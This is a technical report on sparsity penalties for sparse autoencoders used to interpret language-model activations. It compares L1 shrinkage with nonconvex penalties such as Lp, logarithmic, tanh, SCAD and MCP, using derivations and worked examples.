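# Nonconvex and annealed sparsity penalties for sparse autoencoders

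## Sparse autoencoders, the L1 penalty and shrinkage

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers use SAEs to study the inner workings of language models because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for such mixtures. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that this works because few concepts are present at any one time. If so, it may be possible to find these directions by searching for a set that can describe the activations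 with only a few directions active on any input.

A penalty in the SAE's training loss usually keeps the number of active latents small. The standard choice, the L1 penalty, adds a term proportional to the sum of the activations. It also makes the SAE underestimate the activations that it keeps, which researchers call shrinkage or feature suppression. One family of attempts to remove this effect uses nonconvex penalties, whose gradient gets smaller as an activation grows.

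### The standard autoencoder

Take an activation vector $x$ of length $n$, for example the outputs of one layer of a language model at one token (a word or a piece of a word). The SAE has $M$ hidden units, or latents, and $M$ normally exceeds $n$. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. The encoder turns $x$ into $M$ non-negative numbers, the activations of the latents:

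$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

The function ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, so a latent is off unless its row of the encoder matrix matches the input strongly enough. The bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ sets how strongly. The decoder then builds the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and $f_i$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. The vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ works as an origin, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts the matrices and biases by gradient descent to lower the following loss, averaged over a large set of activation vectors:

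$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which equals the sum of the activations because they are never negative. A larger coefficient $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder, which computes the sparse combination of features for each input in one pass. They had first tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms, which find this combination by a relaxed optimisation or a greedy search. They chose an autoencoder because it scales to very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion activation vectors) and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot use. The choice matters for shrinkage because a single encoder output determines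 both whether a latent is active and how strongly.

### Why L1 stands in for a count

The goal is to keep L0, the number of active latents, small, but gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly. A latent adds one to the count whether its activation is 5 or 0.01, and adds nothing only when its activation is exactly zero. The derivative of L0 is therefore zero at every positive activation and undefined at zero, so it provides no signal to lower an activation from 0.01 to 0. No efficient way around this is known, because finding the sparsest exact combination of given directions is NP-hard.

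The L1 penalty has slope one at every positive activation, so it always supplies a gradient. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that it is also the tightest convex relaxation of L0, which means roughly that no other convex function comes closer to the L0 count without exceeding it. A convex penalty adds no local minima of its own, although the SAE's loss as a whole is still not convex, since training changes the activations and the decoder that multiplies them at the same time. Unlike L0, however, L1 penalizes larger positive activations more than smaller ones.

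### Shrinkage in a single latent

Suppose that an SAE has one latent, that its direction $d$ has length one, and that the biases are zero. Taking half the squared error to keep the algebra tidy, the loss on a given input is a function of the activation $f \geq 0$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - f d \rVert_2^2 + \lambda f = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert_2^2 - f\,(d \cdot x) + \tfrac{1}{2} f^2 + \lambda f$$

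Write $z$ for $d \cdot x$. With $\lambda = 0$ the minimum lies at $f = z$, so $z$ is the activation that reconstruction alone would give. With the penalty in place the derivative is $f - z + \lambda$, and setting it to zero yields

$$f^{*} = \begin{cases} z - \lambda & \text{if } z > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The L1 penalty sets every latent with $z \le \lambda$ to zero, which gives the desired sparsity. It also subtracts $\lambda$ from every remaining activation, which serves no purpose because shrinking a latent that stays active doesn't make the description any sparser. The amount subtracted equals the slope of the penalty, which for L1 is the same for large activations as for small ones.

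If the squared error is not halved, the activation shrinks by $\lambda/2$ instead of $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* with $\lambda = 1$ and an ideal activation of 1. The optimal activation is then 1/2, although the SAE could have reconstructed the input perfectly.

Statisticians have long known about shrinkage from the lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, showed that it is a substantial problem for SAEs trained on language models. Their loss divides the squared error by the dimension $n$ and gives the penalty a coefficient $c$, so a latent with true strength $g$ has an activation of $g - cn/2$. With the values from their experiments, $c = 0.002$ and $n = 512$, the formula gives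 a reduction of about 0.51. A latent of strength 5 would lose about a tenth of its activation, one of strength 1 would lose about half, and one of strength 0.5 would drop to zero. In this simple case, the reduction does not depend on how often the latent is active, because the frequency multiplies both the error and the penalty and cancels.

### The scaling loophole

Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column leaves each product $f_i d_i$ unchanged. The reconstruction and the set of active latents stay the same, but the L1 penalty halves. Nothing in the loss prevents gradient descent from continuing to shrink the activations and grow the decoder columns until the penalty is close to zero and no longer enforces any sparsity. Lu and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero. A penalty that counts the active latents avoids it,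 because this rescaling doesn't change the count.

There are two usual remedies. Bricken and colleagues require every decoder column to have length one. The activation $f_i$ then has a definite meaning, namely the length of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. The other remedy leaves the columns free and writes their lengths into the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

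Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, credit this form to Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Halving $f_i$ while doubling $d_i$ no longer lowers the penalty. Neither remedy reduces shrinkage. Under the weighted penalty, the product $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$ replaces $f$ in the derivation above and is reduced by the same $\lambda$.

### How researchers measure an SAE

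For a trained SAE, L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Squared error measures reconstruction quality directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) divides it by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so that figures from different layers are easier to compare.

Squared error does not show whether the SAE has kept the parts of the activation that the language model uses. Loss recovered is a measure of that. One runs the language model with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations and records its cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$, the average loss on predicting the next token:

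$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

The subscript "zero" refers to a run with the activations set to zero. A perfect SAE scores 100% and one that always outputs zero scores 0%. Zeroing a layer's activations can damage a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4, and its loss recovered was 98.2%. By the measure they preferred, GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Small differences in loss recovered near 100% can therefore correspond to large differences in how well the model predicts text.

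Varying $\lambda$ produces a family of SAEs for each training method. The method's sparsity-fidelity frontier is the best reconstruction it reaches at each L0, measured by squared error or loss recovered. One method is better than another if it reconstructs better at every L0, but the comparison only makes sense at equal numbers of latents or equal training compute. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, by having a direction for every possible vector.

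For shrinkage itself, Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$. It is the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to make their squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x \big\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(\hat{x} \cdot x)}$$

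A value of 1 means no overall bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. In the one-latent example, where the activation is 1/2 and should be 1, $\gamma$ is 1/2. However, $\gamma$ is an average in which strong activations count most. For example, two latents with orthogonal directions might be active equally often but never together, one with strength 10 and the other with strength 1. If the penalty reduces each activation by 0.5, $\gamma$ is about 0.95, even though the weaker latent loses half its activation.

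### Architectures that leave magnitudes alone

Changing the shape of the penalty is one way round shrinkage. The three main alternatives change the encoder.

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 in advance, so Gao and colleagues could drop the sparsity penalty when they applied the method to language models.

A gated SAE has two encoder paths, one that determines which latents are active and one that estimates their magnitudes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty only to the first path, so it does not penalize the magnitude estimates.

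A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. It outputs zero when the encoder's value is below the threshold and passes the value through unchanged when it is above. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalize L0 directly and train with a straight-through estimator, which supplies a substitute gradient near the threshold, where the true one is missing.

### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

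Wright and Sharkey trained L1 SAEs with 2,048 latents on every layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. On average, the reconstructions had 84% to 89% of the norm of the inputs in the first five layers and over 99% in the last layer. Not all of this shortfall is shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that an imperfect SAE's reconstructions are shorter than its inputs even when $\gamma$ is exactly 1, because the part of the input that it misses adds nothing to their length. For example, an unbiased SAE that misses a fifth of the squared norm would produce reconstructions with about 89% of the input norm.

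The better evidence in the post comes from trying to correct the shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each latent its own scaling factor, and trained these factors and the decoder on squared error alone. The norm ratio in the first five layers rose to between 92% and 98%, removing between 45% and 80% of the shortfall. Squared error fell by about 9%, and the damage the SAE does to the language model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) fell by 24%. Training only the scaling factors reduced the error by 6% and the damage by 16%. Training the encoder along with the decoder and scaling factors didn't help, because without a penalty the SAEs stopped being sparse.

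The fitted factors agree with the one-latent formula on strength but not on frequency. Wright and Sharkey found that weaker latents needed larger factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of strength. The correlation almost vanished (−0.08) when they used the absolute increase instead of the factor, as a constant offset implies, although it was 0.38 after they controlled for frequency. Latents that were active more often also needed more correction, with a correlation of 0.79 for the factor and 0.57 for the absolute increase. The formula does not account for this relationship with frequency. It is derived for one latent in isolation, so it is at best an approximation for thousands of real latents that overlap and share inputs.

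Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured $\gamma$ directly on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. It was below 1 for the standard SAEs and fell further as $\lambda$ rose, while for gated SAEs it stayed close to 1.

### Refitting the magnitudes

A more exact test separates the selection of latents from the estimation of their magnitudes. After the encoder determines which latents are active on each input, only those latents' activations are adjusted to minimize squared error, with the activations kept non-negative and the decoder fixed. If a penalty has pushed the activations down, this refitting should raise them. Gao and colleagues ran this test on language-model activations and found that refitting raised the latent activations of ReLU SAEs on average but did not tend to raise those of TopK SAEs.

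Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test in a toy model, where the experimenter knows the true features. The toy network compresses 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is zero on 95% of inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features count for more than others in training, and the network ends up representing 22 of them and dropping 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations and compared two at nearly the same sparsity, on 5,000 activation vectors held out from training:

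| SAE | L0 | Fall in squared error after refitting | Mean change in active magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

Refitting thus removed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction error. The rise in magnitudes is a clearer sign of shrinkage than the fall in error, because refitting to the optimum cannot increase the error, and it cut the TopK SAE's error by almost two thirds with no shrinkage to undo. Much of the 91% presumably comes from the ordinary imprecision of an encoder that estimates its magnitudes in one pass.

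The size of the effect should not carry over to language models. Four adjustable coefficients in a space of 8 dimensions can fit a large part of almost any vector, but activations in GPT-2 small, one of the smaller language models in common use, have 768 dimensions. The paper is a single-author preprint that reports the refit at one sparsity level, with no spread across training runs. Bal treats all its toy-model figures as calibration for an easy case. The experiment does support the direction of the bias, which agrees with the algebra and with Gao and colleagues' result.

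Refitting is a much less complete fix on real activations. Gao and colleagues found that it lowered the error of ReLU SAEs but closed only part of the gap to TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found something similar on GELU-1L. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of a standard SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage, bringing $\gamma$ back near 1, but gave only a small part of the improvement that gated SAEs show on the frontier. They infer that the rest comes from better directions. An L1 penalty acts throughout training, while the SAE is still learning which directions to use, and correcting the magnitudes afterwards does not change those directions. A replacement for L1 therefore has to improve the frontier as well as $\gamma$.

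## How the shape of a penalty determines shrinkage

The calculation for a single latent works for any penalty. Suppose an activation $f$ costs $\lambda\varphi(f)$ instead of $\lambda f$, where $\varphi(0)=0$ and $\varphi$ rises with $f$. Up to a constant, the loss on one input is then

$$J(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - z)^2 + \lambda\varphi(f), \qquad f \ge 0,$$

where $z$ is again the activation that reconstruction alone would give. At a minimum with $f > 0$ the derivative is zero, so

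$$z - f = \lambda\varphi'(f).$$

The left side is the shrinkage. An active latent loses $\lambda$ times the slope of the penalty at its own activation.

The penalty's slope at zero keeps weak latents off. At $f = 0$ the derivative of $J$ is $\lambda\varphi'(0) - z$, so a small activation raises the loss whenever $z$ is below $\lambda\varphi'(0)$. The penalty's slope at large activations determines how much strong latents shrink. L1 has the same slope in both places, so it cannot keep weak latents off without shrinking strong ones. A nonconvex penalty can be steep near zero and nearly flat at large activations.

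Shrinkage also depends on whether the penalty is bounded. A bounded penalty adds at most a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, however strong the activation. If the penalty is also concave, its slope must fall faster than $1/f$. Raising the activation from $f/2$ to $f$ increases $\varphi$ by at least $\tfrac{f}{2}\varphi'(f)$. Because $\varphi$ is bounded, this increase must tend to zero as $f$ grows, so $f\varphi'(f)$ does too. The square root and the logarithm are unbounded, and their slopes tend to zero more slowly.

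*Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (Fan and Li, 2001) studies the same one-variable problem for regression coefficients. It proposes that a good penalty should give an estimate that is nearly unbiased when the true coefficient is large, exactly zero when it is small, and continuous in the data. A penalty whose slope is zero at large values meets the first requirement. The estimate has exact zeros if the minimum of $f + \lambda\varphi'(f)$ is positive, and it is continuous if that minimum is at $f = 0$. Among the Lp penalties, only L1 gives both exact zeros and continuity, but its estimates are biased.

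### A catalogue of shapes

The table gives the total penalty on an activation, including $\lambda$. The subscript + means negative values become zero, and $\mathrm{sech}^2(u)$ equals $1 - \tanh^2(u)$.

| Penalty | Cost of activation $f$ | Slope | Slope at zero | Slope at large $f$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\lambda f$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | none |
| Lp, $0<p<1$ | $\lambda f^p$ | $\lambda p f^{p-1}$ | infinite | falls as $f^{p-1}$ | none |
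| Logarithm | $\lambda\log(1 + f/\epsilon)$ | $\lambda/(f+\epsilon)$ | $\lambda/\epsilon$ | falls as $1/f$ | none |
| Tanh | $\lambda\tanh(cf)$ | $\lambda c\,\mathrm{sech}^2(cf)$ | $\lambda c$ | falls as $e^{-2cf}$ | $\lambda$ |
| SCAD | $\lambda\int_0^f \min\{1, \tfrac{(a - t/\lambda)_+}{a-1}\}\,dt$ | $\lambda$ up to $f=\lambda$, then $\tfrac{(a\lambda - f)_+}{a-1}$ | $\lambda$ | zero from $a\lambda$ | $\tfrac{(a+1)\lambda^2}{2}$ |
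| MCP | $\lambda\int_0^f (1 - \tfrac{t}{m\lambda})_+\,dt$ | $(\lambda - f/m)_+$ | $\lambda$ | zero from $m\lambda$ | $\tfrac{m\lambda^2}{2}$ |

Fan and Li proposed the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) penalty. It behaves like L1 up to $\lambda$, then its slope falls linearly to zero at $a\lambda$. They recommend $a = 3.7$, which they chose by computing the expected error under a normal prior.

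*Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (Zhang, 2010) introduced the minimax concave penalty (MCP). (We write $m$ for Zhang's $\gamma$ because $\gamma$ denotes the relative reconstruction bias in this report.) MCP's slope starts to fall at zero, so it can fall more gradually than SCAD's and still reach the same endpoint. Zhang chose the shape for this reason. A penalty's maximum concavity is the fastest rate at which its slope falls. Among all penalties with slope $\lambda$ at zero and no slope beyond $m\lambda$, MCP has the smallest maximum concavity, $1/m$.

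The logarithmic and Lp penalties became prominent in compressed sensing, which tries to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) minimizes the logarithmic penalty by solving a series of weighted L1 problems. After each round, an entry with current value $f$ gets the weight $1/(f+\epsilon)$, which is the slope of the logarithm at $f$. A concave function lies below its tangents, so lowering the weighted L1 penalty also lowers the logarithmic penalty. Any concave penalty can therefore be read as an L1 penalty whose rate depends on the current size of the activation. In the paper's example, a signal of length 512 with 130 non-zero entries was recovered from 256 random measurements. Plain L1 left a largest error of 0.49, one reweighting reduced this to 0.24, and a second gave exact recovery.

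Chartrand (2007), in *Exact reconstruction of sparse signals via nonconvex minimization*, ran the same kind of test with powers below one. For a signal with 16 non-zero entries out of 512 and 48 frequency measurements, L1 left a relative error of 41%, while $p = 0.5$ recovered the signal exactly. Over many random trials, $p = 0.5$ recovered signals with almost twice as many non-zero entries per measurement as L1 could. Most of the benefit came from the first reductions in $p$, with a noticeable gain already at 0.95 and smaller gains after that. Both experiments used known directions and an iterative solver, whereas an SAE has to learn its directions and estimates activations in one pass, so gains of this size may not carry over.

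The penalty closest to tanh in this literature is the arctangent, $\arctan(f/\epsilon)$, which Candès and colleagues mention as a bounded alternative to the logarithm. *Convergence of the Safeguarded Augmented Lagrangian Method under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz constraint qualification* (Kanzow and Krüger, 2026) lists conditions for a bounded substitute for the L0 count. The substitute should be concave and non-decreasing on positive values, approach the count as its width parameter shrinks, and equal exactly 1 beyond a finite point. SCAD and MCP meet all of these conditions after rescaling. Tanh meets all but the last, since it approaches 1 without reaching it. The gap is negligible in practice, because $\tanh(4)$ is already 0.9993.

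Each family of penalties ranges from roughly L1 to roughly L0. Lp equals L1 at $p = 1$ and approaches L0 as $p \to 0$. The log penalty is nearly linear when $\epsilon$ is large compared with the activations. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, it approaches a count of active latents, provided it is rescaled to keep the penalty at an activation of 1 fixed. The tanh penalty is nearly linear over the relevant range when $c$ is small, and adds almost exactly $\lambda$ per active latent when $c$ is large. SCAD approaches L1 as $a$ grows, and MCP does so as $m$ grows.

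Zhang puts the L0 limit of MCP at $m \to 0$, while *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (Furuhashi, Kuroda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at $m \to 1$. They differ because the solution and the penalty function match L0 at different values of $m$. At $m = 1$, the one-latent problem already has the same solution as under L0, with every surviving activation at full strength, but the penalty function still has a sloping stretch that disappears only as $m$ goes to zero.

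### One latent at a matched threshold

The coefficient $\lambda$ has a different effect for each shape, so comparing penalties at the same $\lambda$ is uninformative. With $\lambda = 1$, L1 switches a latent on at $z = 1$, the square root at 1.5, and the logarithm with $\epsilon = 0.1$ at about 2.5. A small amount of shrinkage is also weak evidence without the threshold. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.07$ shrinks $z = 3$ only to 2.93, but it also keeps every latent above 0.07. One can compare shapes fairly by choosing $\lambda$ for each penalty so that all of them switch the latent on at the same $z$, here 1, and then comparing their effects on stronger latents. For trained SAEs, the equivalent is a comparison at equal L0.

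The latent should be on if some positive $f$ gives a lower loss than zero. Writing out $J(f) < J(0)$ and dividing by $f$ gives

$$z > \frac{f}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{\varphi(f)}{f}.$$

The threshold is the smallest value of the right side over all $f > 0$. For L1 the right side is $f/2 + \lambda$, which is smallest as $f$ approaches zero, so the threshold is $\lambda$ and the matched value is $\lambda = 1$. At $z = 3$ the activation is $3 - 1 = 2$.

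For the square root, the right side is $f/2 + \lambda f^{-1/2}$. Its derivative, $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} f^{-3/2}$, is zero at $f = \lambda^{2/3}$. Substituting this back gives

$$\text{threshold} = \tfrac12\lambda^{2/3} + \lambda\cdot\lambda^{-1/3} = \tfrac32\,\lambda^{2/3}.$$

A threshold of 1 therefore requires $\lambda = (2/3)^{3/2} \approx 0.544$. At that threshold, the activation jumps from 0 to $\lambda^{2/3} = 2/3$. For $z = 3$, the activation satisfies $f + 0.272/\sqrt{f} = 3$. Iterating $f \leftarrow 3 - 0.272/\sqrt{f}$ from $f = 3$ gives 2.843, then 2.839, and converges to 2.838.

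For a general power $p$, the same steps give an activation at the jump of $2(1-p)/(2-p)$ times the threshold. This fraction is 0.18 for $p = 0.9$ and two thirds for $p = 0.5$, and it approaches 1 as $p$ goes to zero.

For the logarithmic penalty, we have to solve for the threshold numerically. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the stationarity condition at $z = 1$ gives $\lambda = (1-f)(f+0.1)$. Requiring the loss at $f$ to equal the loss at zero then gives $f \approx 0.739$ and $\lambda \approx 0.219$. With this $\lambda$, the stationarity condition at $z = 3$ is $f^2 - 2.9f - 0.081 = 0$, whose positive root is 2.93.

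For tanh with $c = 4$, the penalty is almost at its upper limit when $f = 1$. An active latent therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, while an inactive one adds $\tfrac12 z^2$ in reconstruction error, so the threshold is very nearly $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. The matched value is $\lambda \approx 0.500$. At $z = 3$ the shrinkage is $2\,\mathrm{sech}^2(12)$, or about $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

SCAD and MCP have the same threshold as L1 for the usual settings of $a$ and $m$. *The Lambert Penalty* (Yüzbaşı, 2026) compares them at a common entry threshold, with $a = 3.7$ and $m = 3$. The table adds SCAD and MCP to the example.

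| Penalty | Matched $\lambda$ | Activation at the threshold | $z = 1.5$ | $z = 3$ | $z = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| Square root | 0.544 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 2.84 | 9.91 |
| Logarithm, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.219 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 9.98 |
| Tanh, $c = 4$ | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| SCAD, $a = 3.7$ | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.59 | 10.00 |
| MCP, $m = 3$ | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 10.00 |

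The penalties differ most in their effect on latents just above the threshold. At $z = 1.5$, SCAD shrinks the activation as much as L1 does, because its slope has not yet begun to fall. The square root removes a third of the activation at the threshold and about 5% at $z = 3$. Furuhashi and colleagues report that the logarithm reduces bias but does not eliminate it, and attribute the remaining bias to its lack of a ceiling. The results in the table are consistent with this, but the lack of a ceiling is an incomplete explanation. The arctangent has a ceiling and still leaves some bias at every activation, because it never becomes exactly flat.

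Instead of matching thresholds, Fan and Li adjusted $\lambda$ until their rules gave the same estimate for a coefficient of 3, because they wanted to compare total error under noise. Their rules therefore agree at that one strong coefficient but can have different thresholds, so the comparison cannot show how much each rule shrinks coefficients at a given level of sparsity.

### How shrinkage brings in the wrong latents

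Shrinkage also affects which latents are active. Suppose an input is an exact sum of three orthogonal directions, all well above the threshold. L1 removes $\lambda$ from each activation, so the reconstruction error contains $\lambda$ times each direction. A fourth latent, absent from the input, has a direction with a cosine of 0.4 with each of the other three. Its inner product with the error is $3 \times 0.4\lambda = 1.2\lambda$, which exceeds the threshold $\lambda$, so it activates. L1 therefore uses four latents even though three could reconstruct the input perfectly, no matter how large the three activations are.

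With the matched logarithm and three latents of strength 3, the error contains only 0.07 of each direction. The fourth latent's match is about 0.09, far below the 2.19 needed to overcome the slope at zero. This result depends on the ratio of the slope at large activations to the slope at zero, which is 1 for L1 and very small for every other penalty in the catalogue.

Zhang's simulations show the same effect in regression. Each of 100 runs had 300 observations and 200 predictors in correlated groups, and a method succeeded if it selected exactly the right predictors. At a standard penalty level and with 10 true predictors, the lasso succeeded in 45% of runs, SCAD in 71% and MCP in 77%. With 40 true predictors, the figures were 0%, 27% and 81%. Shrinkage leaves more error when there are more true predictors, so the lasso deteriorates fastest. The same effect may explain part of the gap that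 remains after refitting an L1 SAE's magnitudes.

The advantage depends on strong signals. In Yüzbaşı's simulations, convex methods, including the lasso, remained competitive when signals were weak or predictors were strongly correlated. Shrinkage makes noisy estimates more stable, and a penalty that removes it quickly reduces this benefit.

### From the slope to the measured bias

The one-latent formula gives the shrinkage of a single activation, while the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ describes a whole SAE with thousands of overlapping latents. A short derivation, original to this report, connects the two, and its conditions deserve attention because it has not been published elsewhere.

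Take the loss without the factor of one half, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i \varphi(f_i).$$

Write $r = \sum_i f_i d_i$ for the reconstruction without its bias, and $y = x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ for the part of the input it should match. Now multiply every activation by a common factor $s$ while leaving the decoder alone. The loss becomes

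$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - s r \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i \varphi(s f_i).$$

A ReLU encoder can make this change exactly, by multiplying its weights and its bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ by $s$ and compensating for the subtracted decoder bias in the usual way. If training has reached a stationary point, the derivative at $s = 1$ must therefore be zero:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}(y \cdot r) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i f_i\varphi'(f_i) = 0.$$

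The factor that would make the squared error alone as small as possible is $s^{*} = \mathbb{E}(y \cdot r)/\mathbb{E}\lVert r \rVert_2^2$. Solving the previous line for $\mathbb{E}(y \cdot r)$ gives

$$s^{*} = 1 + \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i f_i\varphi'(f_i)}{2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r \rVert_2^2}.$$

Without a decoder bias, $\gamma$ is exactly $1/s^{*}$. With a decoder bias, stationarity in the biases makes the average error $\mathbb{E}(x - \hat{x})$ zero, and the same steps give $1/\gamma$ if we replace $r$ with $\hat{x}$ in the denominator.

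We can check this against the two-latent example in the first section, where the latents had strengths 10 and 1 and each lost 0.5, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. The mean total activation is 5 and the mean squared norm is 45.25, so $s^{*} = 1 + 5/90.5 \approx 1.055$ and $\gamma \approx 0.95$, as before.

The identity requires that training has converged with $\lambda$ and the shape of the penalty fixed, that the averages are taken over the training distribution, and that no other term in the loss depends on the scale of the activations. The decoder columns must also have a fixed length, or the penalty must include their lengths by replacing $f_i$ with $f_i\lVert d_i \rVert_2$. Otherwise, because of the scaling loophole, there is no stationary point with a positive penalty.

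Each latent contributes $f\varphi'(f)$ to the numerator:

- For L1 this is $f$, so the bias is proportional to the total activation.
- For Lp it is $p f^p$, or $p$ times the penalty itself.
- For the logarithm it is $f/(f+\epsilon)$, which is close to 1 for any activation well above $\epsilon$. The sum is then roughly L0.
- For tanh it is $cf\,\mathrm{sech}^2(cf)$. This never exceeds 0.45, peaks near $f = 0.77/c$, and vanishes for strong latents.

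The next table multiplies these contributions by the matched values of $\lambda$ from the example. Those values are for the halved squared error, so the 2 in the denominator drops out.

| Penalty | $f = 0.1$ | $f = 1$ | $f = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Square root | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Logarithm, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Tanh, $c = 4$ | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

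Weak activations contribute more under tanh than under L1. A tanh SAE therefore has $\gamma$ near 1 only if weak activations are rare or strong activations make the squared norm in the denominator large.

For an Lp penalty, one can compute $\gamma$ from quantities that training code usually records. If $P$ is the average value of the penalty term, including $\lambda$, then

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 1 + \frac{p\,P}{2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}.$$

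At equal $P$ and equal reconstruction norm, replacing the L1 penalty with a square-root penalty halves the remaining correction. The formula also helps check convergence, because if the measured $\gamma$ is far from the predicted value, either training has not converged or one of the formula's conditions fails. The magnitude path of a gated SAE has no penalty, so the same argument gives $\gamma = 1$, close to the value Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured.

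A version for individual latents follows from rescaling one activation and leaving the others alone. For a decoder column of length one, the best factor for latent $i$ is

$$1 + \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i\varphi'(f_i)]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]}.$$

Under L1, a weaker latent needs a larger factor, as Wright and Sharkey found. Frequency cancels out of the formula even when latents overlap, so the correlation they found between the factor and frequency must have another source. It may come from incomplete training, from refitting all latents and the decoder together when the formula holds everything else fixed, or from both.

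### Two local minima

A penalty that is steep near zero can keep a latent off even when turning it on would lower the loss. With the tanh penalty at $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a latent with $z = 1.5$ has a loss of 1.125 when it is off and 0.5 when its activation is 1.5, so it should be on. At zero, however, the derivative of the loss is $\lambda c - z = 2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so the loss rises to 1.180 at $f \approx 0.16$ before it falls. Gradient descent on the activation from zero would stay there. Zero remains a local minimum up to $z = \lambda c = 2$, twice the threshold above which turning the latent on lowers the loss. Conversely, a local minimum with the latent on exists from $z \approx 0.64$, well below the threshold.

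Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. The range is 0.84 to 2.19 for the matched logarithm. For the square root, it starts at 0.79 and has no upper limit, because the slope at zero is infinite and zero is a local minimum for every $z$. *Iterative Log Thresholding* (2013) shows that reweighted L1 with small steps, starting from the unpenalized value, leads to the local minimum of the logarithmic problem rather than the global one. In the example, this method would keep a latent with $z = 0.9$ on, although switching it off would give a lower loss.

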